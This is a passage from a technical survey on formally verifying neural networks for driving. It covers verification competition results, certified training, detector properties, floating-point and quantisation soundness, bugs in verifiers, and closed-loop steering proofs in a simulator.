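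Postovan and Erașcu kept the number of parameters low partly to make verification easier. In one design, adding max pooling cut the parameter count from about 1 million to 52,000, but accuracy fell from 81.54% to 1.42%. Rescaling the values after the last pooling layer raised accuracy only to 39.55%. The three benchmark networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, far fewer than VGG16, but their smaller size didn't help them pass verification. None of the seven teams mentions using the purely Boolean encoding that suits such networks, so the competition results can't be used to judge that approach.

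### The 2026 competition

The next edition took place in July 2026, with 13 tools from 11 teams. α,β-CROWN again came first, PyRAT third, NeuralSAT fourth, NNV fifth and CORA sixth (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

A newcomer, vibecheck, came second. Wehbe and Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It combines methods described earlier, including zonotopes, linear bounds with adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its ranking suggests that the main techniques are now well enough known for an AI system to assemble them into a competitive verifier, but doesn't show that the code is sound on queries outside the competition.

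SuperSimple, which Kaulen wrote as a baseline, came ninth. It runs an attack, then tries linear bounds, and stops if neither settles the query. It never splits a ReLU. SuperSimple entered all 30 benchmarks, while the four tools below it entered only 11 to 17, so its rank partly reflects how many benchmarks it entered. One purpose of the baseline is to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to be useful for measuring progress.

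The organisers also now require a counterexample's image to lie exactly inside the perturbation set. If the network's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still earns its points, but the organisers no longer use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong. This protects verifiers from penalties caused by rounding but leaves some contradictions between tools unresolved.

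### Training a network to be verifiable

Engineers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network scores the training images. Interval training, which Gowal and colleagues described in 2018, calculates the loss from interval bounds instead. For each training image, it uses the lowest score the bounds allow for the correct class and the highest they allow for every other class. The loss falls only if the bounds tighten or the correct class's scores rise relative to the others, so training favours small weights and ReLUs whose inputs stay on one side of zero.

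Suppose that training subtracts 0.2 from the input of each ReLU in the three-pixel network:

margin = 0.25 − ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.2) − ReLU(x2 − x3 − 0.2)

For the uniform row with ε = 0.1, both ReLU inputs now range from −0.4 to 0. Neither ReLU can become active, so even interval bounds give the exact margin of 0.25, compared with a bound of −0.15 for the original network. But the new network ignores any drop in brightness of up to 0.2 between neighbouring pixels, so it labels the row (0.65, 0.5, 0.35) "plain surface", while the original labels it "edge". On real images too, ignoring small differences makes a network easier to verify but less accurate.

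Training on the interval loss alone usually lowers accuracy a great deal. Later methods therefore combine it with an adversarial loss, computed on the worst altered image that an attack can find. An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and interval bounds overestimate it, so a mixture can be closer to the true value than either. De Palma and colleagues published some of the strongest results of this kind in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024). The table gives their approximate figures.

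| Data | ε | Accuracy on clean images | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 80% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 39% | 26% |
| ImageNet, scaled to 64×64 pixels | 1/255 | 23% | 13% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The network verified at 8/255 misclassifies nearly half of them even when they are unaltered, an error rate no manufacturer could accept in a car. Newer methods may have improved on these figures, but the error rate would have to fall a great deal to become acceptable.

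Interval training with a small loss weight may reduce clean accuracy much less than training with a large one. One of the competition's two vision transformers was trained with an interval loss weighted at 0.01, and it classifies 62.21% of clean images correctly, compared with 59.78% for the one trained without that loss. The two also differ in depth, patch size and training ε, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interval loss.

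Networks trained this way still need a strong verifier. The 2026 competition included a new benchmark called "challenging certified training", with 60 queries on six networks and an average limit of six minutes per query. The CORA team's benchmark compares ordinary, interval-based and zonotope-based training, but its networks are fully connected, with seven layers of 250 neurons. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved only 22 of the CORA benchmark's 180 queries and refuted 131.

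### How small the proved changes are

An ε of 1/255, the size used in the transformer benchmark, allows each value to change by one brightness level, which nobody could see in a photograph. A change of 8/255 looks like faint grain at most. A pixel box needs ε = 0.5 to include the same sign in half the light, which is about 16 times 8/255 and 127 times 1/255.

The gap between verified and real perturbations is even wider for camera movement. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 0.01 millimetres in less than a millionth of a second. In a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a 0.00025-degree turn shifts the image by less than a hundredth of a pixel. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 queries, on convolutional networks with up to 7.4 million parameters.

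MetaRoom computes the highest and lowest value that each pixel takes during the movement and gives the verifier the resulting box. This discards the link between the pixels, which the previous section identified as the main weakness of boxes. The movements are probably tiny because larger ones would make the boxes too wide for the verifier to prove anything.

The proofs for visible changes in the previous section use only one or two parameters to describe each change, which helps the verifier just as having only two inputs does for the lattice networks. To verify a full-sized sign classifier under a change that a driver would notice, a tool would have to handle a network of several million parameters together with a compact description of the change. The cGAN results suggest that network size alone doesn't rule this out, since three tools solved every query on networks with up to 68 million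 parameters. However, each of those queries restricts the five inputs to small ranges.

### What can be specified for a detector

A proof about a sign classifier does not help if the detector misses the sign, and cars also rely on detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles.

A detector outputs a long list of candidate boxes. Each has a confidence, a score for every class and four coordinates. For the box that marks a certain sign, one can require three things of every image in the perturbation set:

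- The box persists, so its confidence stays above a threshold.
- The box keeps its class, so the score of that class stays above all the others.
- The box stays in place, so it overlaps the sign's true box by at least a stated ratio.

The confidence and class requirements are linear in the outputs, like those for a classifier. Overlap is more difficult because engineers usually measure it as *intersection over union* (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. These areas are products of coordinates, so an ordinary linear query can't express the ratio.

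A verifier can still bound the overlap by first computing a range for each of the four box coordinates, using any of the methods described earlier, and then finding the smallest overlap these ranges allow. Suppose the true box measures 20×20 pixels and the ranges allow each edge of the predicted box to lie up to 2 pixels inside or outside the true edge.

The obvious method, dividing the smallest possible intersection by the largest possible union, gives too low a ratio because no single box can have its edges both inside and outside the true one. The intersection is smallest when all four edges move inwards, which gives 16 × 16 = 256. The predicted box is largest when they all move outwards, with an area of 24 × 24 = 576, so the union is at most 576 + 400 − 256 = 720. The ratio is 256/720, or 0.36, which is below the common requirement of 0.5.

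There is a tighter way. If three edges stay fixed, the overlap never increases as the fourth moves away from the true edge in either direction. The minimum therefore occurs when every edge is at one end of its range, which leaves only 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check:

| Predicted box | Intersection | Union | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edges 2 pixels inwards | 256 | 400 | 0.64 |
| Whole box shifted by 2 pixels in both directions | 324 | 476 | 0.68 |
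| All edges 2 pixels outwards | 400 | 576 | 0.69 |

The other combinations lie above 0.64, so the requirement of 0.5 holds. This minimum is exact for the four ranges, but the network's true minimum may be higher because its coordinates may never reach their worst values together.

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) proposes an interval method for the overlap. In tests on runway detection during landing and on handwritten digits, the method gave better results than plain interval arithmetic. *Formal Verification of Object Detection* (Raviv, Elboher and colleagues, 2024) shows how to pose detector properties to verifiers built for classifiers. It defines several kinds of attack on a detector, and its experiments on common datasets revealed errors in the networks tested.

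### Detectors in the competition

The Yolo benchmark uses a reduced version of YOLOv2, a detector that finds all objects in one pass. The α,β-CROWN team replaced most of the network with a much smaller one and trained it on adversarial examples. The reduced version takes a 52×52-pixel image and outputs five candidate boxes for each cell of a 13×13 grid, 845 boxes in total.

The property holds if, for every altered image, at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. Showing that one particular box never fails is enough to prove this. But the property can also hold because a neighbouring box succeeds wherever the original one fails, and a verifier that bounds each box separately would not detect this.

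α,β-CROWN proved 61 of the 72 queries, NeuralSAT 52 and PyRAT 40. NNV reported 71, but the doubts about its CIFAR-100 result may apply here too. Nobody found a counterexample. As described, the property doesn't require the box to stay in place by any stated ratio, and it allows the detector to report objects that aren't there. A car that brakes for an imaginary pedestrian could still pass.

The images are also unrealistically small. Shrinking a camera frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 52 would reduce a 40-pixel-wide sign to about one pixel. A detector in a car needs images large enough to keep distant signs visible, but larger images add inputs and ReLUs to the network.

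The CCTSDB benchmark is named after a Chinese traffic sign dataset. Its detectors have about 100,000 parameters, and only two inputs vary. Kaulen and colleagues don't explain what these inputs represent, but two numbers would be enough to set the position of a patch, as in OccRob. Both α,β-CROWN and PyRAT solved all 39 queries, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. With only two inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs, as with the lattice networks.

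The Collins Aerospace benchmark has a network with 1.8 million parameters and about 1.2 million inputs, as many values as a 640×640 colour image. Both tools solved all six queries by finding counterexamples. An attack only requires running the network and computing its gradient, so it remains practical at this size. Because all six properties were false, neither tool proved robustness at this realistic input size, and the results don't show whether either could.

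### What happens after the network

The Yolo property concerns the network's raw output. Driving software then converts that output into boxes, discards those with low confidence, and applies *non-maximum suppression*. Because several candidate boxes usually surround the same object, this step keeps the most confident one and deletes any other that overlaps it by more than a set ratio.

Removing overlapping boxes can undo the guarantee, even though the proof about the network's raw output remains correct. Suppose a verifier proves that a box labelled "speed limit 30" keeps a confidence of at least 0.7 for every image in the set. On one of these images, a box labelled "speed limit 80" appears in nearly the same place with a confidence of 0.8. If the software compares boxes across all classes, it deletes the correct box and keeps the wrong one. If it compares only boxes of the same class, it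 keeps both, and a later step must select between them.

To cover suppression, one could also require that no overlapping box of another class becomes more confident than the correct one. For the reduced detector, this means comparing the correct box with up to 844 others and bounding its overlap with each, when both boxes can move. A verifier could skip boxes too far away to overlap, but each remaining box adds a condition to prove.

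The surviving box also determines the sign classifier's crop, so the classifier's perturbation set has to include every crop the detector's proof allows, as well as the original change to the image. The benchmarks treat detectors and classifiers separately, so their results include no proof that covers both.

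## From the verified model to the code that runs

The proofs described so far apply to a formula over real numbers, but a car runs a program that evaluates this formula with limited precision, on images that other software has already altered. The verifier itself may also contain errors.

### Why the order of addition matters

Most networks compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Between 67 million and 134 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 has no effect. The result of a longer sum can therefore depend on the order of the steps:

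(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The formula for a convolution doesn't specify the order in which to add its terms. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units and then adds their partial results, and a different processor model may split it differently. Software libraries also contain several algorithms for the same convolution, and the choice among them can depend on the batch size, the number of images the network processes at once. An image of a sign may therefore get slightly different scores on its own than in a batch with 31 others.

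Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five convolution routines in one library, PyTorch, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. Their rounding errors already differ after the first layer. The least accurate is Winograd convolution, which is faster but increases rounding error.

These errors matter only when the worst margin is close to zero. In the three-pixel network with ε = 0.1, the worst margin is 0.05, and rounding changes it by less than a millionth.

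### Images and networks that exploit rounding

To find images with a margin that small, Jia and Rinard trained two small convolutional networks, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the mixed-integer encoding to Gurobi. The search has three steps:

1. Dim a photograph to find the brightness at which the verdict switches between "robust" and "not robust", and stop just on the robust side. The aim is to come within one ten-millionth of the switch.
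2. Find the image in the pixel box with the smallest margin.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to small patches of that image, run the real code each time, and keep the changes that lower the margin.

The row (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) shows why the first step helps. Multiplying every pixel by α also multiplies the drops in brightness by α, so for ε = 0.03 the worst margin is 0.19 − 0.2α. The verdict switches at α = 0.95. At α = 0.9499999 the network is still robust, but its worst margin is 2×10⁻⁸, which is smaller than the 3×10⁻⁸ error that storing a single pixel value near 0.6 can cause.

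Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset with all five routines, 320 cases in total. In 82 cases, they found an image that changed the label even though the verifier had ruled this out. Winograd convolution accounted for 32 of the 82. In 18 cases, the image from the second step changed the label without any random search.

The experiment used ordinary networks, but the brightness of its images was tuned to a critical value to seven digits, which sunlight would almost never match. If worst margins were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about one image in a million would have a worst margin within 10⁻⁶ of zero. The method is therefore a realistic threat mainly where an attacker can feed image files directly into the system.

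CROWN, a less precise verifier, was harder to fool. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds are too loose to prove such a small margin. To fool it, Jia and Rinard had to build a network with a neuron that, in exact arithmetic, never quite becomes active anywhere in the box. The network's label depends on whether that neuron's output exceeds 10⁻⁷. Rounding can push the output over this limit, and the attack worked on all five routines.

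*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) also uses specially built networks. These networks exploit rounding errors in the verifier's own mixed-integer solver, so the robustness the verifier computes differs from the actual robustness.

Even a verifier that makes no numerical errors can approve a network that fails in the car. Suppose someone adds three neurons with constant outputs of 100,000,000, 1 and 100,000,000 to the three-pixel network. A neuron d in the next layer adds the first two outputs and subtracts the third, and the last layer adds d − 1 to the margin. In exact arithmetic d is 1, so the margin doesn't change and the proof for ε = 0.1 is correct. A processor that adds from left to right in 32-bit floating point gets d = 0, so the margin drops by 1 and the network labels every image "edge". A processor that adds in another order may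 not show the fault.

A supplier could use this to hide a fault that appears on the car's hardware but not on the test bench. An engineer would notice a weight of 100,000,000, but Jia and Rinard point out that several layers with modest factors can produce the same extreme values. The risk applies to manufacturers that buy their networks. Networks that come out of ordinary training don't pose it, and a manufacturer that trains its own can largely rule it out.

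### Bounds that allow for rounding

A verifier can include rounding in its bounds. If a computer adds n numbers in any order, the total error is at most about

(n − 1) · 6×10⁻⁸ · (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

For the neuron d above, this limit is about 24. A verifier that includes it can't rule out d = 0, so it correctly returns "unknown". However, the limit is usually much larger than the actual error. For a neuron that adds 576 products of size up to 1, the limit is 0.02, which is thousands of times the typical error, and the limits grow from layer to layer.

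The verifier can get tighter bounds by following the order that the code actually uses and rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The proof then covers only that code. Jia and Rinard warn that switching to Winograd convolution or to a chip with lower precision would invalidate it, and they ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. They also considered solvers that compute with exact fractions, but these are slow, and their results hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of offered. Verifying ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 guarantees nothing without a proven limit on the rounding error.

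PyRAT is one of the few tools whose developers claim floating-point soundness. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the claim has no restriction, and PyRAT ran on a server without a graphics processor. In the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, the claim applies "on CPU", but PyRAT ran on a server with a graphics processor, so its fastest results may lack this guarantee. If so, keeping floating-point soundness means giving up the hardware that makes large convolutional networks feasible to verify.

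The competition can't settle such borderline cases. Its organisers now run every claimed counterexample in a fixed version of one library on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdict reproducible but not independent of the implementation.

### Networks that compute with small integers

Many embedded devices run a quantised version of a network, which replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers with small integers, often of 8 bits. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, describe a conversion in which the integer n stands for n/2^F, where F is the number of fractional bits. The software multiplies each weight by 2^F and rounds the result to a whole number. When the network runs, each neuron adds up products of integers, divides the sum by 2^F and drops the remainder.

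Quantisation errors are much larger than floating-point errors and can change the verdict in either direction. The next table shows this for the three-pixel network with ε = 0.1, where every pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The weights are 1 and −1, so only the pixels are rounded, each to the nearest available value.

| Fractional bits | 0.6 becomes | 0.4 becomes | Worst margin | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
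| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | no (tie) |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | no (tie) |
| 5 | 0.59375 | 0.40625 | 0.0625 | yes |
| exact arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 | yes |

Adding a third bit makes the network more precise but no longer robust, and adding a fifth makes it robust again. In a seven-neuron example from Giacobbe and colleagues, the effect of adding bits also depends on the input range. For inputs within 1 of 1.5, their network is robust with one or three fractional bits but not with two. For inputs within 2 of 4.5, it is robust with two bits but not with one or three. The three-bit version happens to compute the same values as exact arithmetic, so a proof that the original network is robust in the first range would not hold for the two-bit version, and neither would a counterexample from the second range.

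Giacobbe and colleagues therefore verify the integer program itself. They encode every multiplication, addition and shift as a bit-level formula and give it to Boolector, an SMT solver for such operations. When the formula added the products in long sums one after another, the solver timed out on every query above 6 bits. With a balanced tree, which adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it found every attack on a digit classifier with 890 neurons at 6 to 10 bits. The median time was 3 hours and 41 minutes, and the longest was under 16 hours. Using Reluplex on the original network gave some wrong answers about the quantised ones, and more of them as the number of bits fell. Giacobbe and colleagues also found that acceptable robustness takes more bits than accuracy alone would suggest.

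A network with 890 neurons is far too small for a car. The competition's three binarised traffic sign networks are much larger and their arithmetic is nearly exact, but no tool proved any query on them in 2025. According to Ladner and colleagues, the two most accurate ones also contain 832 and 2,368 real-valued parameters, which rescale values between layers and can introduce rounding errors. A verifier has to convert these parameters into whole-number thresholds or account for the errors.

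Engineers can avoid bit-exact verification if the margin proved for the original network is larger than the most that rounding can reduce it. In the three-pixel network, rounding to steps of size s moves each pixel by at most s/2, so the difference between two pixels changes by at most s. The quantised margin is then at least 0.05 − s. Five bits give s = 0.031, so versions with five or more bits are robust. In a deep network, rounding error adds up over the layers, and engineers have to prove a bound on it that holds for every image in the perturbation set. This method needs a verifier that outputs a lower bound on the margin, not just "robust".

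Coarse steps can also remove floating-point errors. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and hidden values to multiples of fixed steps, so that every exact sum is a multiple of some s. If the implementation's error is always below s/2, rounding to the nearest multiple of s recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of addition. In the three-pixel network, brightness values that are multiples of 1/255 already make this possible, because rounding errors are thousands of times smaller than 1/255.

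### What happens to the image before the network

Software processes the camera chip's readings before the classifier receives an image. It reconstructs the colours, adjusts the exposure and contrast, and may compress the frame. It then cuts out the sign, resizes the crop and rescales the pixel values to the range that the network expects. Most proofs start after all of these steps.

Resizing alone can determine the label. Suppose the camera records the plain surface in the example as six pixels of 0.5, and software reduces them to three. A speck of dirt turns one of the two pixels that are reduced to x2 black. If the software averages each pair, x2 becomes 0.25 and the margin is exactly zero. If it keeps every second pixel, x2 is 0 and the margin is −0.25 when the dirty pixel is kept, but x2 is 0.5 and the margin is 0.25 when it is dropped. A proof about the three-pixel input is correct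 in all these cases, but its implications for dirt on the lens depend on the resizing code.

How easily a verifier can include a step depends on the mathematics of that step.

| Step | How to include it in the proof |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers, cropping at a fixed place, resizing with fixed weights | Exactly, as one more affine layer |
| Contrast curve | Straight lines above and below the curve, as for a ReLU |
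| Rounding to 256 levels | An extra error of up to half a level per value |
| JPEG compression | A limited error for each frequency in a block of 8×8 pixels |
| Automatic exposure | A range of brightness and contrast settings |
| Crop chosen by a detector | A range for each edge of the box, or the detector itself |

Sometimes the existing proof also covers resizing. If each new pixel is a weighted average with positive weights, as in bilinear interpolation, changing the camera's pixels by at most ε changes each new pixel by at most ε. A proof that covers all changes up to ε after resizing therefore also covers all changes up to ε before it. Bicubic interpolation uses some negative weights, and halfway between pixels in both directions it can enlarge a change by a factor of 1.56. A proof for ε = 0.1 after resizing then only guarantees the result for changes of up to 0.064 in the camera's pixels.

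JPEG compression is harder to handle because it rounds so coarsely that a small change in a pixel can make a rounded value jump. The compressor splits each block into 64 frequencies and rounds the strength of each to a multiple of a fixed step. Rounding therefore changes each strength by at most half a step, which a verifier can treat as an additional perturbation. The resulting set includes every image the compressor could produce, but also many that it never would.

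Power engineers have built outside calculations into the network itself. Their competition benchmark, ml4acopf, uses networks that predict how electricity flows through a grid. They appended the physical equations, including sines and cosines, as extra layers because the older format for properties couldn't express them. Ladner and colleagues report that the new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one query. An engineer could therefore state a property of a detector, the cropping step and a classifier together, though a verifier would still have to bound all three.

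All of this requires a precise description of each step. Camera suppliers may not publish descriptions of their steps, and a software update can change those steps. Even an exact formula may contain operations that verifiers don't support, as with the sensor blur in veriFIRE.

### Finding errors in verifiers

A verifier with a sound method can still give wrong answers if its code has a bug. A late bug in Agate, a newcomer to the 2026 competition, produced invalid counterexamples, which the organisers' check exposed. False proofs are harder to catch. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query about vision transformers. The designers had removed all images with known counterexamples, so no other tool could contradict it. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

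Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, address this by building networks with known but well-hidden counterexamples. For each test image, they choose a random point near the edge of its pixel box and train the network to misclassify it. They also train the network on adversarial examples so that it classifies the rest of the box correctly. At the chosen point, the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the correct one, because a larger margin would make the point easier to find. They keep the query only if strong attacks, with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, fail to find a counterexample.

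The benchmark contains 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also includes ordinary queries without a planted counterexample, so that developers can't pass the test by never reporting a proof. The table shows how many of the 206 false properties each tool reported as proved, calculated from the published percentages.

| Tool | False proofs | Affected networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting ReLUs | 10 | average pooling |
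| NeuralSAT, splitting ReLUs | 10 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh activation, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The last two tools didn't support the vision transformers, so they ran on only 186 of the queries. A tool can also avoid false proofs by proving few queries. On networks with one convolutional layer and ReLUs, PyRAT proved 25% of the ordinary queries and α,β-CROWN proved up to 45%.

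The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a library they use, auto_LiRPA. It didn't account for neighbouring pooling windows that overlap or leave gaps, so it computed wrong bounds in those cases without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. For Marabou, the cause remained unknown, though its developers suspected the connection to Gurobi.

Two tools that share a library can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. This also affects the competition, where the main evidence against a false proof is another tool's counterexample. The competition included SoundnessBench in 2025, and the updated version used in 2026 has 60 queries on two networks.

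Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, uses queries whose correct answers are known from logic, so it can expose both false proofs and missed proofs. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, generated 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none, with 2 to 100 variables, and translated each into a ReLU network much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof of NP-completeness. One output reaches 1 when the inputs satisfy the formula. A second output becomes positive when any input lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the property excludes such inputs. But every network has a single hidden layer with no convolution or pooling, so the benchmark would not have triggered the pooling bug.

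Developers can also test a verifier while it runs, although passing these tests doesn't prove that it has no errors. ACT, another tool in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the hidden values lie within the computed bounds. If a verifier claimed that h1 is at most 0.15 in the three-pixel network, the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) would expose the error because it gives h1 = 0.2.

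### Proofs that another program can check

A more reliable safeguard is a written proof that a much simpler program can check, like the Marabou certificate described earlier. The checker confirms that the leaves of the tree cover every case, then adds up the weighted constraints for each leaf, with no need to search. Every floating-point weight is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so the checker can do this in exact arithmetic and rule out rounding errors in the search. An error in Marabou's search then leads to a rejected certificate instead of a false proof.

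SAT solvers have produced proofs of this kind for years, in standard formats that independent checkers can read. A purely Boolean query about a binarised network can use these solvers and checkers directly, but far fewer proof-producing tools are available for other networks. Zhou and colleagues object that proof production is tied to a particular verifier, so it can't be used to test most others.

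The overhead comes from storing and checking every leaf. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, β-CROWN examined about 510,000 cases per query on one network. A certificate that recorded one 32-bit number for each of 10,000 neurons in every case would take up 20 gigabytes for a single image. Many of these numbers would be zero, so a real certificate could be much smaller. Checking also takes longer because exact arithmetic is slower than floating-point arithmetic on a graphics processor. Fast verifiers could in principle produce certificates too. Any permitted slopes and multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier would only have to record the ones it found, and the checker could recompute each bound without repeating the optimisation.

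A certificate proves a statement about the network and property that the checker receives. If the checker reads them through the same faulty software as the verifier, it will confirm a proof about the wrong network. For example, a checker built on auto_LiRPA's mistaken version of average pooling would have accepted the false proofs. The property file carries the same risk. Until 2026 the competition's format had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what the tools accepted. The new format has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers in several programming languages.

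## From single images to a moving vehicle

A proof for one test photograph doesn't cover the next frame from a car's camera, so proofs about test images only sample what a moving car sees. Suppose a verifier proved robustness for all 12,630 test images of GTSRB. These are 30 photographs each of only 421 physical signs, so the effective sample size is closer to 421 than to 12,630. If those signs were a random draw from the signs on the road, one could be 95% confident that the proof would fail for less than about 0.7% of new signs, because the 95% limit after no failures in n independent trials is about 3/n. No verifier comes close to proving every image robust against a change that a driver would notice.

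The second gap is between an error on one image and its effect on the vehicle. A wrong label on one frame may have no effect if the driving software compares it with earlier frames, but a small steering error that persists can take a car out of its lane. A proof about the vehicle therefore has to cover the *closed loop*, in which the network's output moves the vehicle and so changes the next image. Most research on this uses networks that steer, brake or estimate a position, because their output affects the movement directly. These networks output a number instead of a label, and the property to prove is that this number, or the vehicle's position, stays within a range.

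### Steering between clear air and fog

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained four small convolutional networks to steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A separate controller holds the speed at 8.94 metres per second (20 mph), and the network sets the steering angle five times a second from one front camera's image. Two networks drive a highway loop and two drive an urban arterial road. On each road, one network learned only from clear conditions and the other also learned from fog, night and low sun. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the arterial networks have 50,944 and 101,888.

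To build the perturbation set, the simulator renders the road twice from the same camera position, once in clear air and once in, say, fog. The set contains every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The verifier therefore has one unknown, the strength s. Ghalan and colleagues had first tried a standard formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well (R² = 0.848), but it affected the network far more strongly than the rendered fog did. Every formula in the section on lighting and blur carries the same risk, because it can produce images that look right but affect a network differently from the real condition.

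CROWN then bounds the steering angle on each of 16 pieces that together cover the whole range of s. The three-pixel network shows why the verifier covers the whole range and why it divides it. The network's output is now a steering command, h1 − h2, and the row is (0.5, 0.5, 0.7) in clear air and (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) in fog. The command is 0 for both rows, but halfway between them the row is (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) and the command is 0.1, which a test at the two ends misses. Over the full range, the second ReLU is unstable and CROWN's upper bound is 0.2. If the verifier cuts the range at s = 0.5, both ReLUs are stable in each half and the upper bound is exactly 0.1, the true maximum.

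On the real networks, using only four pieces left one case with a bound of 1.07 times the permitted error. Optimising the slopes of the lower lines, as α,β-CROWN does, took much longer and gained almost nothing.

### How much steering error the lane allows

Ghalan and colleagues derive the permitted steering error from the width of the lane:

1. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m of room on each side.
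2. A constant steering error Δδ turns a car with wheelbase L and speed v at a rate of (v/L)·Δδ. After t seconds its heading is off by (v/L)·Δδ·t.
3. The car drifts sideways at v times this heading error. Over T seconds the drift adds up to v²T²Δδ/(2L).
4. With L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 seconds, the drift reaches 0.668 m when Δδ is 0.84°. As a share of the maximum steering angle of 70°, this is 0.0120.

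An error of this size that lasts for a single control step of 0.2 seconds moves the car less than a centimetre. Ghalan and colleagues therefore test the average deviation in steering over a lap instead of testing each frame separately. They record images at regular points along the lap, 133 of them on the arterial road, and at each one compute how far the disturbance moves the steering from its value on the clear image. A network passes if no choice of disturbance strengths, one for each point, pushes the average beyond 0.0120 in either direction. An earlier version tested the worst single frame, but it rejected networks that drove cleanly.

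They also ran every case in the simulator for three laps with the condition at full strength. The table shows the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, which must not exceed 0.668 m.

| Road | Trained on | Condition | Driving | Proved within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear only | fog | 0.40 m | yes |
| Highway | clear only | night | left the lane | no |
| Highway | clear only | low sun | left the lane | no |
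| Highway | all four | fog | 0.11 m | yes |
| Highway | all four | night | 0.26 m | yes |
| Highway | all four | low sun | 0.16 m | yes |
| Arterial | clear only | fog | left the lane | no |
| Arterial | clear only | night | left the lane | no |
| Arterial | clear only | low sun | left the lane | no |
| Arterial | all four | fog | 0.59 m | no |
| Arterial | all four | night | 0.30 m | no |
| Arterial | all four | low sun | 0.67 m | yes |

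All four networks also stayed in their lane in clear conditions, but the proofs for those four cases are trivial because the deviation from the clear image is zero by definition. The proof result matched the driving result in 10 of the 12 informative cases.

Both disagreements concern the arterial network trained on all four conditions, which drove safely in fog and at night but failed verification. Ghalan and colleagues found actual choices of strengths that take the average to 1.18 and 1.21 times the tolerance, so loose bounds did not cause the failures. In these choices, the strength changes from point to point, always taking the value that pushes the steering furthest in the same direction. No single strength along the whole road does this. The proof is therefore a stricter test than the drive was, and arguably stricter than any real night would be.

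### Does the proof explain the driving?

Ghalan and colleagues chose T = 1.85 seconds from the steering bias at which cars began to leave the lane in the highway laps, so the six matches on the highway are partly due to this fitting. However, the highway verdicts stay the same for any T within a range whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end, and that range includes the 1.5 seconds or so that surprised drivers need to react. The arterial road is the fairer test because they kept the same T there, and the proof and driving results agree in four of six cases.

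The arterial results are also more sensitive to T. The tolerance shrinks with the square of T, so at T = 1.5 seconds it would be about 1.5 times as large. The two choices of strengths that blocked the proofs for fog and night would then reach only 0.78 and 0.80 of the tolerance.

Ghalan and colleagues' central claim is that the bounds reveal failures between the tested conditions, and their evidence is the arterial network trained only on clear images. At full strength, the computed bias was 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun. At intermediate strengths, it reached 1.01 in fog (at s = 0.41) and 1.87 in low sun (at s = 0.60). Since the car left its lane in both conditions, they conclude that the failure occurred at these intermediate strengths.

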